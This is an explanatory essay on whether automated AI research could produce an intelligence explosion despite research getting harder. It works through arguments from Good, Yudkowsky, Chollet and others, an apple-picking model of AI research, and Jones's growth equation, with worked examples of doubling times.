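# Could an Intelligence Explosion Outrun Diminishing Returns to Research?

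## What the question asks

An intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI capability. AI systems do AI research, the research yields better AI systems, and progress keeps getting faster even without more people or computers. The idea dates from the 1960s and remained theoretical for decades, but AI companies now delegate most of their coding and a growing part of their research to their own systems. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that an explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one. Some of them work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

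However, economists have observed that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research. If AI resembles those industries, research problems might get harder faster than AI researchers improve, and progress would fade.

### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, so this machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

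Good's conclusion does not follow from his premises. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, that successor designs one 5 per cent better, and the improvement keeps halving. Every machine is better than its maker, as Good required, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. To get an explosion, Good needed a further premise about how much harder each improvement is than the last and how far a cleverer designer makes up for the added difficulty.

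Good (1962) supposed that a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more than one with that of a lizard, but that only a "small percentage increase in cost" would then lead to a baby Newton. An intelligence explosion is easy to believe in if the steps near the human level are that cheap, but not if each one costs several times as much as the last.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, named the missing quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor. A chain reaction grows if each neutron gives rise to more than one new neutron on average, and dies out if the average is below one. In the 1942 reactor the average was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, since uranium is not intelligent, but he sorted opinions about AI along the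 same scale. At one end is the "fizzle", in which the easy discoveries have already been made and a million artificial von Neumanns accomplish only logarithmically more than one. In the middle, AI gradually raises the growth rate of an economy that was already growing exponentially. At the far end, an AI system reinvests its gains in its own software and hardware so quickly that no one else can keep up.

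In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Robin Hanson observed that growth slows as innovators use up the easy ideas and speeds up as a larger economy explores more of them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply this point to Good's argument in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They argue that full automation of AI research need not produce an explosion if ideas become harder to find, or if the process hits a bottleneck, an input whose scarcity limits output however much the other inputs grow.

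### Research effort and its returns

To say how much harder research gets, one needs four quantities.

*Research effort* is the amount of research input, usually measured as spending divided by the price of that input. A laboratory that spends $300 million a year on researchers who cost $300,000 each buys 1,000 researcher-years. If its budget doubles while the price of a researcher rises to $400,000, its effort grows only by half, to 1,500. This calculation is awkward for AI because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, the price of computing falls fast while wages do not fall, and no ready-made price index covers both.

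*Research productivity* is the proportional growth of a technology divided by the research effort spent on it. If 1,000 researchers once improved a technology by 10 per cent a year and it now takes 2,000 to achieve the same 10 per cent, research productivity has halved.

An *elasticity* is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. If 1 per cent more computing power yields 0.4 per cent more research results, the elasticity is 0.4. Elasticities multiply along a chain. If a 1 per cent better algorithm makes an AI system 2 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent gain in capability adds 0.3 per cent to research effort, the better algorithm adds 0.6 per cent to research effort.

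The *return to research*, r, is the number of times a technology's level doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort quadruples the technology's level, whereas if r is 0.5, cumulative effort must quadruple for the level to double. When both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of the technology's level divided by the growth rate of cumulative effort.

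People easily mistake falling research productivity for a low r. If a technology quadruples every decade while the effort devoted to it doubles, r is 2. But research productivity still halves every ten years, because the same percentage growth takes twice as much effort. Proof that ideas are getting harder to find is therefore not proof that r is small, and the case for or against an explosion depends on r.

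Estimates of r also depend on which inputs count as effort. Studies of whole industries often use total spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. Chan and colleagues count only labour, because they ask what happens when the supply of computers hardly changes. They note that counting only labour gives a lower r.

### Acceleration and infinity

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, as in 100, 110, 120, 130. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, so growth of 10 per cent gives 100, 110, 121, 133. If the percentage itself rises, from 10 to 20 to 30, the series runs 100, 110, 132, 172, and growth is faster than exponential. In this debate, only a rising percentage counts as acceleration, so a technology that keeps doubling every six months is growing fast but not accelerating.

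Some accelerating growth has a finite-time singularity, meaning it would reach infinity at a definite date if its equation held for ever. For example, if the first doubling takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 3, and so on, the intervals add up to 24 months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. If the doublings instead take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, with the nth taking 12 divided by n, each still comes sooner than the one before, but the sum of the intervals grows without limit, so there is no date at which growth would reach infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) stresses this middle category, in which growth accelerates without a singularity, because the growth equation that most modellers use cannot represent it.

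Authors differ over which of these to call an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and use "self-sustaining acceleration" for growth that speeds up without more outside input. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of advances into months or less. The broader usage suits the dispute better, because people disagree about whether an acceleration would start and how far it would go before it met physical and practical limits. Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, since those limits would intervene first.

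### The choice of unit, and how AI progress is measured

The same history can look linear or exponential depending on the unit. The Elo scale for chess ratings is logarithmic, and on the usual version 400 extra points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten. A chess program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of about 1.8 a year. Ord uses chess to make this point and adds that returns can diminish on one natural scale of intelligence and increase on another. Taking logarithms can remove even acceleration, but it can't remove a singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity.

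This is a serious problem for the many popular versions of the argument that depend on the shape of a capability chart. Cunningham and colleagues avoid it by multiplying two elasticities, one for how strongly better algorithms raise capability and one for how strongly capability raises research effort. Stretching the capability scale raises the first elasticity and lowers the second by the same factor, so the product does not change. A chart of test scores is therefore only weak evidence against an explosion if it is straight, or for one if it bends upward.

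Three measures of AI progress recur in the literature. *Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. One simple version tracks the computing power needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut that requirement by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Algorithmic efficiency has a natural unit, and researchers can compare it directly with research effort.

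The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks into a single score for each model. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), Epoch AI gave OpenAI's flagship model a score of 167. Much like an Elo rating, a score means little except in comparison with other models' scores. Cunningham and colleagues take a slope from Epoch AI's data which implies that a tenfold increase in training compute goes with roughly 15 more points. An ECI that rises by the same number of points each year is therefore compatible with exponential growth in the underlying computing power and algorithmic efficiency.

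A model's *time horizon*, a measure devised by the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The figure is imprecise because the longest tasks in the test take people about 16 hours. Ord's deeper reservation is that a system could have an infinite time horizon and still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples. The time horizon resembles an engineer's mean time between failures, which becomes infinite when a machine stops making mistakes, so an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer task in METR's collection.

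### Who supplies the research effort

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three different situations as one. A technology with 10,000 researcher-years of past work and an r of 1 can serve as an example.

With a fixed research budget, each doubling of the technology takes longer than the last. If r is 1, a constant staff of 1,000 needs ten years to double the cumulative effort, and so to double the technology. The next doubling takes twenty years and the one after that forty. With a higher r, the doubling times still lengthen, but more slowly. They are about four, six and eight years when r is 2.

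If governments or firms raise research effort exponentially, by 7 per cent a year for example, it doubles about every decade. With an r of 1, the technology eventually doubles about every decade too. Industrial progress has usually followed this pattern. It lasts as long as funders can keep enlarging the budget. Once they stop, each doubling of the technology takes longer than the last, as it does under a fixed budget.

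Suppose AI systems do all the research and the stock of computers stays the same. Software that is twice as efficient lets those computers run twice as many AI researchers, so each doubling of efficiency also doubles the research effort. If r is 1, each doubling needs twice as much work as the last but has twice the workforce, so progress continues at an even pace. If r is 0.5, each doubling needs four times the work and takes twice as long, so progress slows. If r is 2, each doubling needs only about 1.4 times the work and takes about 30 per cent less time, so progress accelerates.

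The dispute is about this last situation, in which research effort grows as a by-product of the research itself. Sceptics are right that a constant rate of progress has needed exponentially growing effort, and that no outside funder can pay for exponential growth indefinitely, but neither point settles what happens in this case. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that software improvements double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. An automated workforce that grew at that rate would expand a hundredfold in roughly two and a half years, while the number of American researchers took seven decades to grow by the same factor.

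That comparison assumes that training efficiency translates one for one into more or better researchers, which Chan and colleagues concede it may not. People still do part of the work at AI companies, and experiments need computing power that more researchers do not create. Outside money and self-supplied effort also overlap somewhat, because a better AI system earns revenue that its owner can spend on chips and staff. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a separate economic feedback loop, and expect the larger loops of this kind to run more slowly than the one through software.

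## The argument from exponential cost

Sceptics usually argue from the history of research. Their case has four premises:

1. Fields of research have kept up steady progress only by devoting exponentially more effort to it.
2. The cause lies in research itself, so it would affect any researcher, human or artificial.
3. AI research is no exception.
4. The inputs to AI research cannot grow exponentially for ever.

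If all four are true, self-improving AI systems should make some quick gains and then slow down, because each advance takes more effort than the last and the extra effort runs out.

### What exponential effort buys

Economists have measured rising research effort in several industries, and the indicators in *Science is getting harder* suggest the same for science. Sceptics differ over what that effort achieved. Scott Alexander's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) starts with computer chips. The number of transistors grew by about 35 per cent a year while more and more researchers worked on them, so exponentially growing effort produced exponential improvement. Alexander thinks we should expect the same of science by default, and that it would be strange if exponentially more researchers did speed up progress.

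François Chollet, an AI researcher best known for the Keras programming library, took a gloomier view in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), arguing that exponential effort produces only linear progress. The number of scientists grew roughly tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century, yet he judged that physics advanced no further between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. He had no measurements to support this, so he built a model. In it, a field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random amount of effort required, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time, each with 100 points of effort, and choose the remaining discoveries that give the most total impact. Over 100 runs, the first researcher achieved 801 points of impact on average, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet called this an exponential decline and concluded that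 exponential growth in resources only offsets it.

His figures support a milder decline than an exponential one. In an exponential decline, each contribution would shrink by the same factor, but the second researcher achieves 39 per cent as much as the first, and the third 79 per cent as much as the second. Total impact rises roughly with the square root of total effort, so two researchers together achieve about 1.4 times as much as one, and three about 1.7 times as much. If that pattern held, exponentially growing effort would still produce exponential progress, at half the growth rate of effort, until the field began to run out of discoveries.

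Computer scientist Ed Felten reached a similar conclusion from chess in a 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially for more than 30 years, while the Elo ratings of chess programs rose linearly. He suggested that machine design might follow the same pattern, with ever cleverer designers making only steady gains. But a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning, and we can't determine from the chess record whether Elo or the odds of winning is the better analogy for skill at designing machines.

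Chollet returned to the subject in 2017 with an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked. Chollet had claimed that self-improving systems show linear progress in practice. Yudkowsky replied that world GDP has grown exponentially on almost any timescale, but he broadly agreed with Chollet about recent physics, mathematics and medicine.

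If exponential effort produces only linear gains, the return to research keeps falling, and an AI workforce expanding through its own discoveries soon can't grow fast enough to compensate. If the gains are exponential too, the return can settle at a constant value, high or low. Algorithmic efficiency has multiplied year after year, so AI software looks more like transistors than like physics as Chollet describes it.

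### Why research gets harder

On the low-hanging fruit account, research gets harder because researchers start with the discoveries that offer the most for the effort. Nobody can make the same discovery twice, so later researchers are left with those that offer less for the same effort.

Alexander favours this explanation and illustrates it with the chemical elements. In the 1670s a man discovered phosphorus in his own urine. Making element 117 required a custom-made isotope of calcium and a global team of theorists, and the element lasted a few milliseconds. An AI chemist would have needed the isotope too, so this explanation is the hardest one for believers in an intelligence explosion to answer.

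Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, take the metaphor literally. The apples are possible improvements to an algorithm. People can reach all of them. AI agents work faster, but reach only the low ones. With different letters for the picking rates, their equation is:

apples remaining = λe^(−hH − aA) + (1 − λ)e^(−hH)

Here λ is the share of apples within an agent's reach, H and A are the sums spent on people and on agents, and h and a are the rates at which people and agents find unpicked apples. The first term counts the low apples, which both can pick, and the second counts the high ones, which only people can pick.

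In a simple example, a tree has 1,000 apples, 600 of them low. Each week an agent picks half the remaining low apples, while a person, at the same cost, picks 10 per cent of all the remaining apples. Working alone, the agent picks 300, then 150, then 75, and its total never passes 600. The person, also working alone, picks 100, then 90, then 81, and overtakes the agent's total in the ninth week.

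The best plan uses the agent first and then people. The agent picks 525 apples in three weeks. In a fourth week it would find about 37 of the remaining 475, whereas a person would find about 47, so from then on the money should go to people. They pick 10 per cent of the remaining apples each week, as they would have without the agent, so the agent gives progress a one-time jump but doesn't change its later pace.

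Most models of automated AI research assume that AI either multiplies the work of human researchers or replaces them, and under either assumption the acceleration lasts. In the apple-picking model, progress jumps again only when a new agent can find improvements that earlier agents couldn't, and running the same agent twice doesn't double the result. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate from the evidence that agents in March 2026 could advance a well-studied algorithm by the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work before they stopped making progress.

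A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible provides an example. Muon, a new training method that came from original human research, cut the time by 21 per cent. Two patches that AI systems contributed to saved about 1 per cent each, through changes such as replacing slow loops with faster library calls. The argument's model leaves out some things that would help agents. A deep discovery by a person often opens up easy follow-up work, and AI also makes people faster.

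Some rival explanations locate the problem in researchers rather than in the stock of discoveries. The economist Benjamin Jones points to a growing burden of knowledge: each generation must learn more than the last before it can contribute, so researchers train for longer and specialise more narrowly. Chollet also used this argument in 2017. Yudkowsky replied that every newborn human has to start from scratch because nobody can copy knowledge into a brain. A company can copy a trained AI system, so it pays for the training once and every copy has the knowledge. The burden would therefore be much lighter for AI researchers than for human ones.

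Adding researchers may not increase output proportionally, because teams may chase the same discovery and the people who join a growing field may be less able than those already in it. *Does AI speed up research?* stresses the second problem and predicts that doubling staff would not double output, because researchers differ so much in their judgement about what to try. Yudkowsky's favourite example is the chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who coordinated their moves in an online forum. Yudkowsky blamed their poor performance on the slowness of human speech. AI systems can exchange information much faster, but copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas and blind spots. Duplicated effort would therefore affect AI researchers too, and might affect them more than human researchers.

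Institutions may also have got worse. *How AI could slow scientific progress* reports that scientific publication grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while actual progress held steady or slowed. Yudkowsky similarly attributed much of the recent stagnation to bureaucracy, which he didn't expect to hamper a single unified agent. An AI company that can test a new training method overnight doesn't need journals or grant committees, so it probably avoids much of this problem, but universities and hospitals that adopt AI still face it. The essay on scientific progress describes AI's effect on science so far as unhealthy on balance, because AI has overstretched processes already under strain.

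The more of the historical decline these human causes explain, the weaker that decline is as evidence about AI researchers. Figures for total research effort can't distinguish wasted effort from scarce discoveries, since both lower research productivity. But it would be surprising if low-hanging fruit explained none of the decline, because people choose easy problems before hard ones in almost every kind of work.

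### Whether AI research follows the pattern

The philosopher David Thorstad expects AI to follow the pattern. According to an online *Summary* of his paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he considers it an extraordinary claim that growth will accelerate for a long period, and thinks it needs extraordinary evidence. He argues that even a slight fall in research productivity would add up over the many rounds of self-improvement that an explosion requires. He also doubts that better hardware makes computers proportionally more intelligent. Transistor counts have risen 33-millionfold in 50 years, and he finds it implausible that computers have become 33 million times more intelligent.

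That last comparison has the same problem with units, because nobody has a scale on which "33 million times more intelligent" means anything definite. Thorstad is aware of this and holds that his opponents must supply one. One commenter on the summary avoided the problem by counting research effort instead of intelligence. If AI cuts the cost of a researcher-year of work far enough and fast enough, the amount of research could explode however one measures intelligence.

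El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, believes that AI's progress so far has already refuted the idea of an intelligence explosion. He reports that annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. He reasons that if AI were automating its own development, each improvement should need less human effort and computing power, but each has needed more of both.

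These figures are weak evidence. Nobody can score more than 100 per cent on MMLU, so gains have to shrink as models approach the top, whether or not research is yielding less. We would also expect rising costs before an explosion starts, while people still do the research. Anthropic judged that its Claude models still led under 1 per cent of its AI research and development in February 2026, and over 26 per cent by August, according to figures cited in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). El Louadi's data end before that change.

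Yudkowsky objects to the historical comparison. Agriculture, science and computers all brought enormous gains, but nobody could use those gains to give people larger brains, faster neurons or better neural algorithms. Discoveries got harder while the discoverers' brains stayed the same. An AI system could use its gains to improve its own hardware and software. Yudkowsky cites human evolution as a case in which brains did change. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently did not require exponentially more natural selection. He admits that this is heavily oversimplified. It is also unclear whether steps that were easy for evolution would be easy for engineers.

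Chollet's 2017 essay contains a partial answer. He argued that most human problem-solving ability resides in external tools such as books, mathematics and computers, which people have been improving all along. Physicists in 1990 had computers that physicists in 1940 lacked, yet on Chollet's account they made no faster progress. This is a good point, because it means that measured research productivity fell despite better tools. But the tools took over only parts of the work, and people went on thinking at the same speed. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers who thought a thousand times faster might speed up AI progress 50-fold, even if slow experiments held them back somewhat, while computers a thousand times faster would speed up today's researchers 5-fold at most. He had no data for either number, but if he is even roughly right, the history of better tools is a poor guide to what better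 researchers could do.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI and science, argues that AI will make discoveries that people have missed. His example is mathematics, where AI models could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024. By the autumn of 2026 they had produced hundreds of results on open questions, some of which had occupied experts for decades, and OpenAI had announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems after 88 hours of work by its system. Patel credits extraordinary persistence and a superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. A system that has read every field and doesn't get tired may easily make discoveries that are out of reach for a specialist with a career to think of.

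Patel thinks AI research suits such systems even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians mostly want understanding and new theories, and he quotes Ord's observation that there is very little evidence of AI systems asking powerful questions or finding profound new fields. AI companies can do without new theories or understanding, because they want a model that costs less to train or scores higher, and they can check that by running it. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher Patel knows, even argues that someone could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

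A critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work is in defining a measure that is worth improving and that a model can't game. In his follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel replied that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also described a study he had funded of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, in which better data explained more of the progress than better designs. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering it better and generating it artificially, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other subjects.

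The mathematician Terence Tao described the same advances more cautiously, in remarks that Cunningham and Shetty quote. AI had by then helped to solve about fifty of the open problems left by Paul Erdős, about 600 remained, and he expected the next big advance in models to solve a few more. The later results went well beyond that, but they still fit the apple-picking model, in which each new generation of AI solves the problems that have come within its reach and then stops. An intelligence explosion would require each system's results to help improve the next system. Patel's evidence shows that the reach of AI systems has grown very quickly, but it doesn't show that their results had this effect, since a proof about fluids does nothing to improve a language model.

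### Where the extra effort comes from

Even if research gets harder for everyone, including AI systems, the sceptic still has to show that research effort can't grow fast enough to keep up. The four premises don't mention the effort that AI systems would supply.

Chollet addressed this in 2012 by imagining an AI system that studies AI and builds each discovery into itself, so that it finds the next one faster. He assumed that the impact of successive discoveries falls by a constant factor. Their total impact then approaches a ceiling, as it does for the halving improvements that defeat Good's argument. The system's speed depends on that total, so it levels off too, and progress fades towards zero as each discovery adds less. Chollet allowed that growth might look exponential at first, and that exponentially growing computing power from outside could keep it linear.

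The result depends entirely on the constant factor, which his simulation does not support. Under the square-root rule that fits his figures, each doubling of the system's knowledge takes four times as much effort, but a system that works twice as fast does that work in twice the time. Progress is therefore linear, without outside help, until discoveries run low. If each doubling took only twice as much effort, progress would be exponential.

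Felten made a similar assumption about the feedback. In his formula, machines improve at a speed proportional to the logarithm of their intelligence, so a rise from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the speed. Intelligence at time T then grows like T log T, barely faster than a straight line. Felten considered such diminishing returns "very plausible" based on his knowledge of complexity theory, which studies how much more computers can achieve with more resources. He conceded that nobody can be certain, and claimed only that believers in an explosion bear the burden of proof.

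In the apple-picking model, by contrast, either outcome is possible. Cunningham and Shetty add a version in which the agent eats the apples and grows. If one more centimetre of height brings two new apples within reach, and each apple adds 0.4 centimetres to the next agent, that centimetre leads to a further gain of 0.8, then 0.64, and growth peters out. If each apple adds 0.6 centimetres instead, the gains are 1.2, then 1.44, and growth sustains itself for as long as the apples stay that dense. Agents pick the low fruit first in both cases. The outcome depends on how densely the apples hang just above the agent's head and how much height each one adds. They call this version a proof of concept and do not estimate either number.

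The same comparison applies to Thorstad's point about compounding. A small rise in difficulty compounds over many rounds of self-improvement, but so does a small rise in research effort, so the outcome depends on which rise is larger.

Both he and Chollet can still argue that bottlenecks would slow progress. Chollet accepts that recursive self-improvement is real, but in an interview titled *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he argued that improving one part of a system soon makes another part the bottleneck. Yudkowsky replied that intelligent agents often work around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy never ran out of wheat in the Middle Ages and still grows exponentially. They sometimes do, but working around limits on physical experiments and chip production can be slow, and a delay of a few years would be enough to prevent a sudden explosion.

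A sceptic has to show more than that growth must end eventually. Yudkowsky compares arguing only that growth must end to dismissing a supernova because it isn't infinitely hot. Thorstad can reasonably ask for sustained growth, since he is attacking strong claims, such as the philosopher David Chalmers's scenario in which machines exceed humans by as much as humans exceed mice. But an acceleration could fall well short of that and still make AI systems 30 or 100 times more productive within a few years.

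The argument from exponential cost therefore depends on each advance in AI making the next one harder by more than it adds to the effort available for finding it. The usual versions of the argument omit or assume this premise. History can provide evidence of how much harder advances become, but little evidence of how much AI will add to research effort, because no earlier technology did its own research. The futurist Ramez Naam defends the premise in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026). He calculates that the feedback from AI into AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than current data suggest before it could sustain itself, but adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

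## Growth models: when feedback outruns diminishing returns

Growth models quantify how much harder each advance makes the next one and how much it adds to research effort, so we can calculate which effect is stronger. Most models in this debate build on an equation from *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), by the economist Charles Jones. Jones wanted to explain how national economies grow, and the researchers in his model were people, but the equation can describe any technology and any kind of researcher.

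### Jones's equation

Call the level of technology A and research effort L. (A and λ have different meanings here from those in the apple-picking equation.) Leaving out a constant that depends on the units, the equation is:

rate of improvement = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The exponent λ allows for duplicated work and poor coordination, which economists call "stepping on toes". If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a year, but if λ is 0.5, doubling progress takes four times as many researchers.

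The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder. If β is 0, a fixed staff achieves the same percentage growth every year. If β is 1, a fixed staff adds the same absolute amount each year, so percentage growth slows. If β is above 1, the absolute gains shrink too.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = L^λ ÷ A^β

More effort raises the growth rate, and more technology lowers it. When technology doubles, effort has to rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ) to keep the growth rate constant. The return to research, r, is λ/β, so this factor equals 2^(1/r). This is the same r as before if effort grows steadily or λ is 1.

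In the growth models Jones criticised, β was in effect zero, so doubling a country's researchers would have permanently doubled its growth rate. Jones pointed out that rich countries had multiplied their researchers without any such result. A positive β explains why. Whether it also rules out an explosion depends on where L comes from.

### Effort from outside

If the staff is fixed, L is constant and the growth rate of A falls as A rises. Each doubling of technology takes 2^β times as long as the one before. In the long run, A grows in proportion to time raised to the power 1/β, which is linear if β is 1 and quadratic if β is 0.5. The growth rate never reaches zero, because the equation puts no ceiling on A. Ord considers the lack of a ceiling an accident of the mathematical form, since slightly more flexible equations easily produce one.

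Now let research effort grow at a constant rate n, as it does when a growing population supplies more scientists every year. Growth is steady when L^λ and A^β rise equally fast, so that their ratio stays the same. L^λ grows at λ times n, and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of technology. Setting the two equal gives:

growth rate of technology = (λ ÷ β) × n = r × n

If effort grows by 4 per cent a year and r is 0.5, technology grows by 2 per cent a year. Growth tends to return to this rate. If technology grows faster, research gets harder more quickly than effort expands, and growth slows again. If technology grows more slowly, effort expands more quickly than research gets harder, and growth picks up.

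Suppose the country doubles the share of its people who do research. Growth jumps, then drifts back to r times n, and technology ends up at 2^r times the level it would otherwise have reached, or 41 per cent higher if r is 0.5. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) also finds, in a recent version of the model, that population growth determines long-run growth, whereas saving and the intensity of research mainly determine levels. Its model can also oscillate, because a large stock of knowledge can make new ideas so hard to produce that innovation collapses, knowledge declines, and ideas become easier to find again.

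There is no explosion in this case, however large r is. With a growing staff, a technology improves at a steady exponential rate whether r is 0.5 or 5, though ten times faster when r is 5. So the steady growth of industries with human researchers is not evidence that r is below 1.

### Effort from the technology itself

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the research effort, so L is proportional to A. Putting this into the growth-rate equation gives:

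growth rate = A^λ ÷ A^β = A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises with every improvement. If λ is smaller, it falls. Since r is λ divided by β, growth accelerates only if r is greater than 1. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which also exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β.)

If λ is 1 and r is 1.2, β is about 0.83. When A doubles, so does the workforce, but the next doubling requires 2^0.83, or 1.78, times as much work. It therefore takes 1.78 ÷ 2 times as long as the last, or about 11 per cent less time. If r is 0.7 instead, β is about 1.43 and the next doubling requires 2.69 times as much work, which takes the doubled workforce about 35 per cent longer.

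The table shows what happens if λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a 32-fold gain | Time to a 1,000-fold gain | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% shorter | 2.8 years | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 4.0 years | 6.3 years | 9.2 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years | 10 years | never |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 9.9 years | 53 years | never |

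At an r of 1.2, successive doublings take 1 year, 0.89, 0.79, 0.71 and so on, so infinitely many fit into 9.2 years. Taken literally, the equation has a finite-time singularity whenever r is above 1.

Even when r is too low for an explosion, feedback greatly speeds up progress. With an r of 0.7, a thousandfold gain that takes 53 years with feedback would take nearly 12,000 years with a fixed human staff, because each doubling would take 2.69 times as long as the last. There may also be a burst at the start that would look very much like an intelligence explosion to people living through it, though economists would classify it as growth that fizzles out. Suppose that automating research multiplies the effort tenfold overnight, in a field where technology had been doubling once a year and r is 0.7. The first doubling takes five weeks. Each later doubling takes longer than the one before, but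 the first eight, a 256-fold improvement, are complete in less than three years. The ninth is the first to take more than a year.

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out an early version of the accelerating case, which Ord retells. Computing speeds had been doubling every two years, and Solomonoff imagined AI taking over the work behind that progress. After one doubling the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. Computing speed reaches infinity after four years. In Jones's terms, Solomonoff assumed a λ of 1 and a β of 0, meaning that chips never get harder to improve. With a β of 0.5, each doubling would take 71 per cent as long as the last instead of half as long, and with a β above 1 there would be no acceleration.

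This kind of feedback may have happened before, with people doing the research. Michael Kremer (1993) studied population over the past million years and found that its growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. He argued that better technology fed more people, who then invented better technology, so both grew faster and faster. The loop broke when people stopped having more children as they got richer. Since then, better technology has not driven growth in research effort, and technology has grown at a steadier pace.

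In the accelerating case, the growth rate depends on the difference between λ and β, while r is their ratio. An r of 1.2 can come from a λ of 1 and a β of 0.83, or from a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.42. With the second pair, each doubling takes only about 6 per cent less time than the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes nearly 18 times as long as the first doubling, compared with 9 times for the first pair. So two forecasters who agree on r can disagree by a factor of two about how long an explosion would take.

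The calculation also assumes that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency gives 1 per cent more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues drop this assumption and multiply r by their two elasticities, one from algorithms to capability and one from capability to research effort. Growth accelerates if the product of all three exceeds 1. If r is 1.2 but a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds only 0.7 per cent to research effort, the product is 0.84 and progress slows.

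People disagree about which way this correction goes. *Rebooting the singularity* concludes that the possibility deserves serious attention, but a commenter objected to its default assumption that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to computing power times efficiency. He also doubted that AI researchers would share the attributes of human ones. Ord thinks the simple model probably underestimates the feedback. The model only adds more AI labour of the same quality, but AI systems could also make their successors more intelligent, and would presumably choose whichever mixture worked best. Ord is right that this option can only strengthen the feedback, though nobody has a good model of what extra intelligence adds to research.

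### Tasks that only people can do

Research in these examples is either all human or all automated. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones instead treat work as a set of tasks, and machines take over more of them over time. If the tasks can't easily replace one another, growth depends on the essential ones that improve most slowly, however good machines become at the rest. They compare this with farming, which became so productive that it now makes up only a small share of rich economies.

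Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 90 of them on tasks that AI can learn to do and 10 on tasks that only people can do. Even if AI does its tasks instantly, the project still takes 10 days. Once research is ten times faster, it can't speed up any further, so growth slows as it does with a fixed staff.

The human part may shrink, however. If it falls from 10 days to 5 and then to 2.5, research speed doubles each time. With a β of 0.83 and a λ of 1, the human part has to fall by about 44 per cent with every doubling of technology to keep growth at the same rate, and by more for growth to accelerate. An explosion would then depend on how fast automation reaches the last human tasks, and a long delay in automating even one of them could end it.

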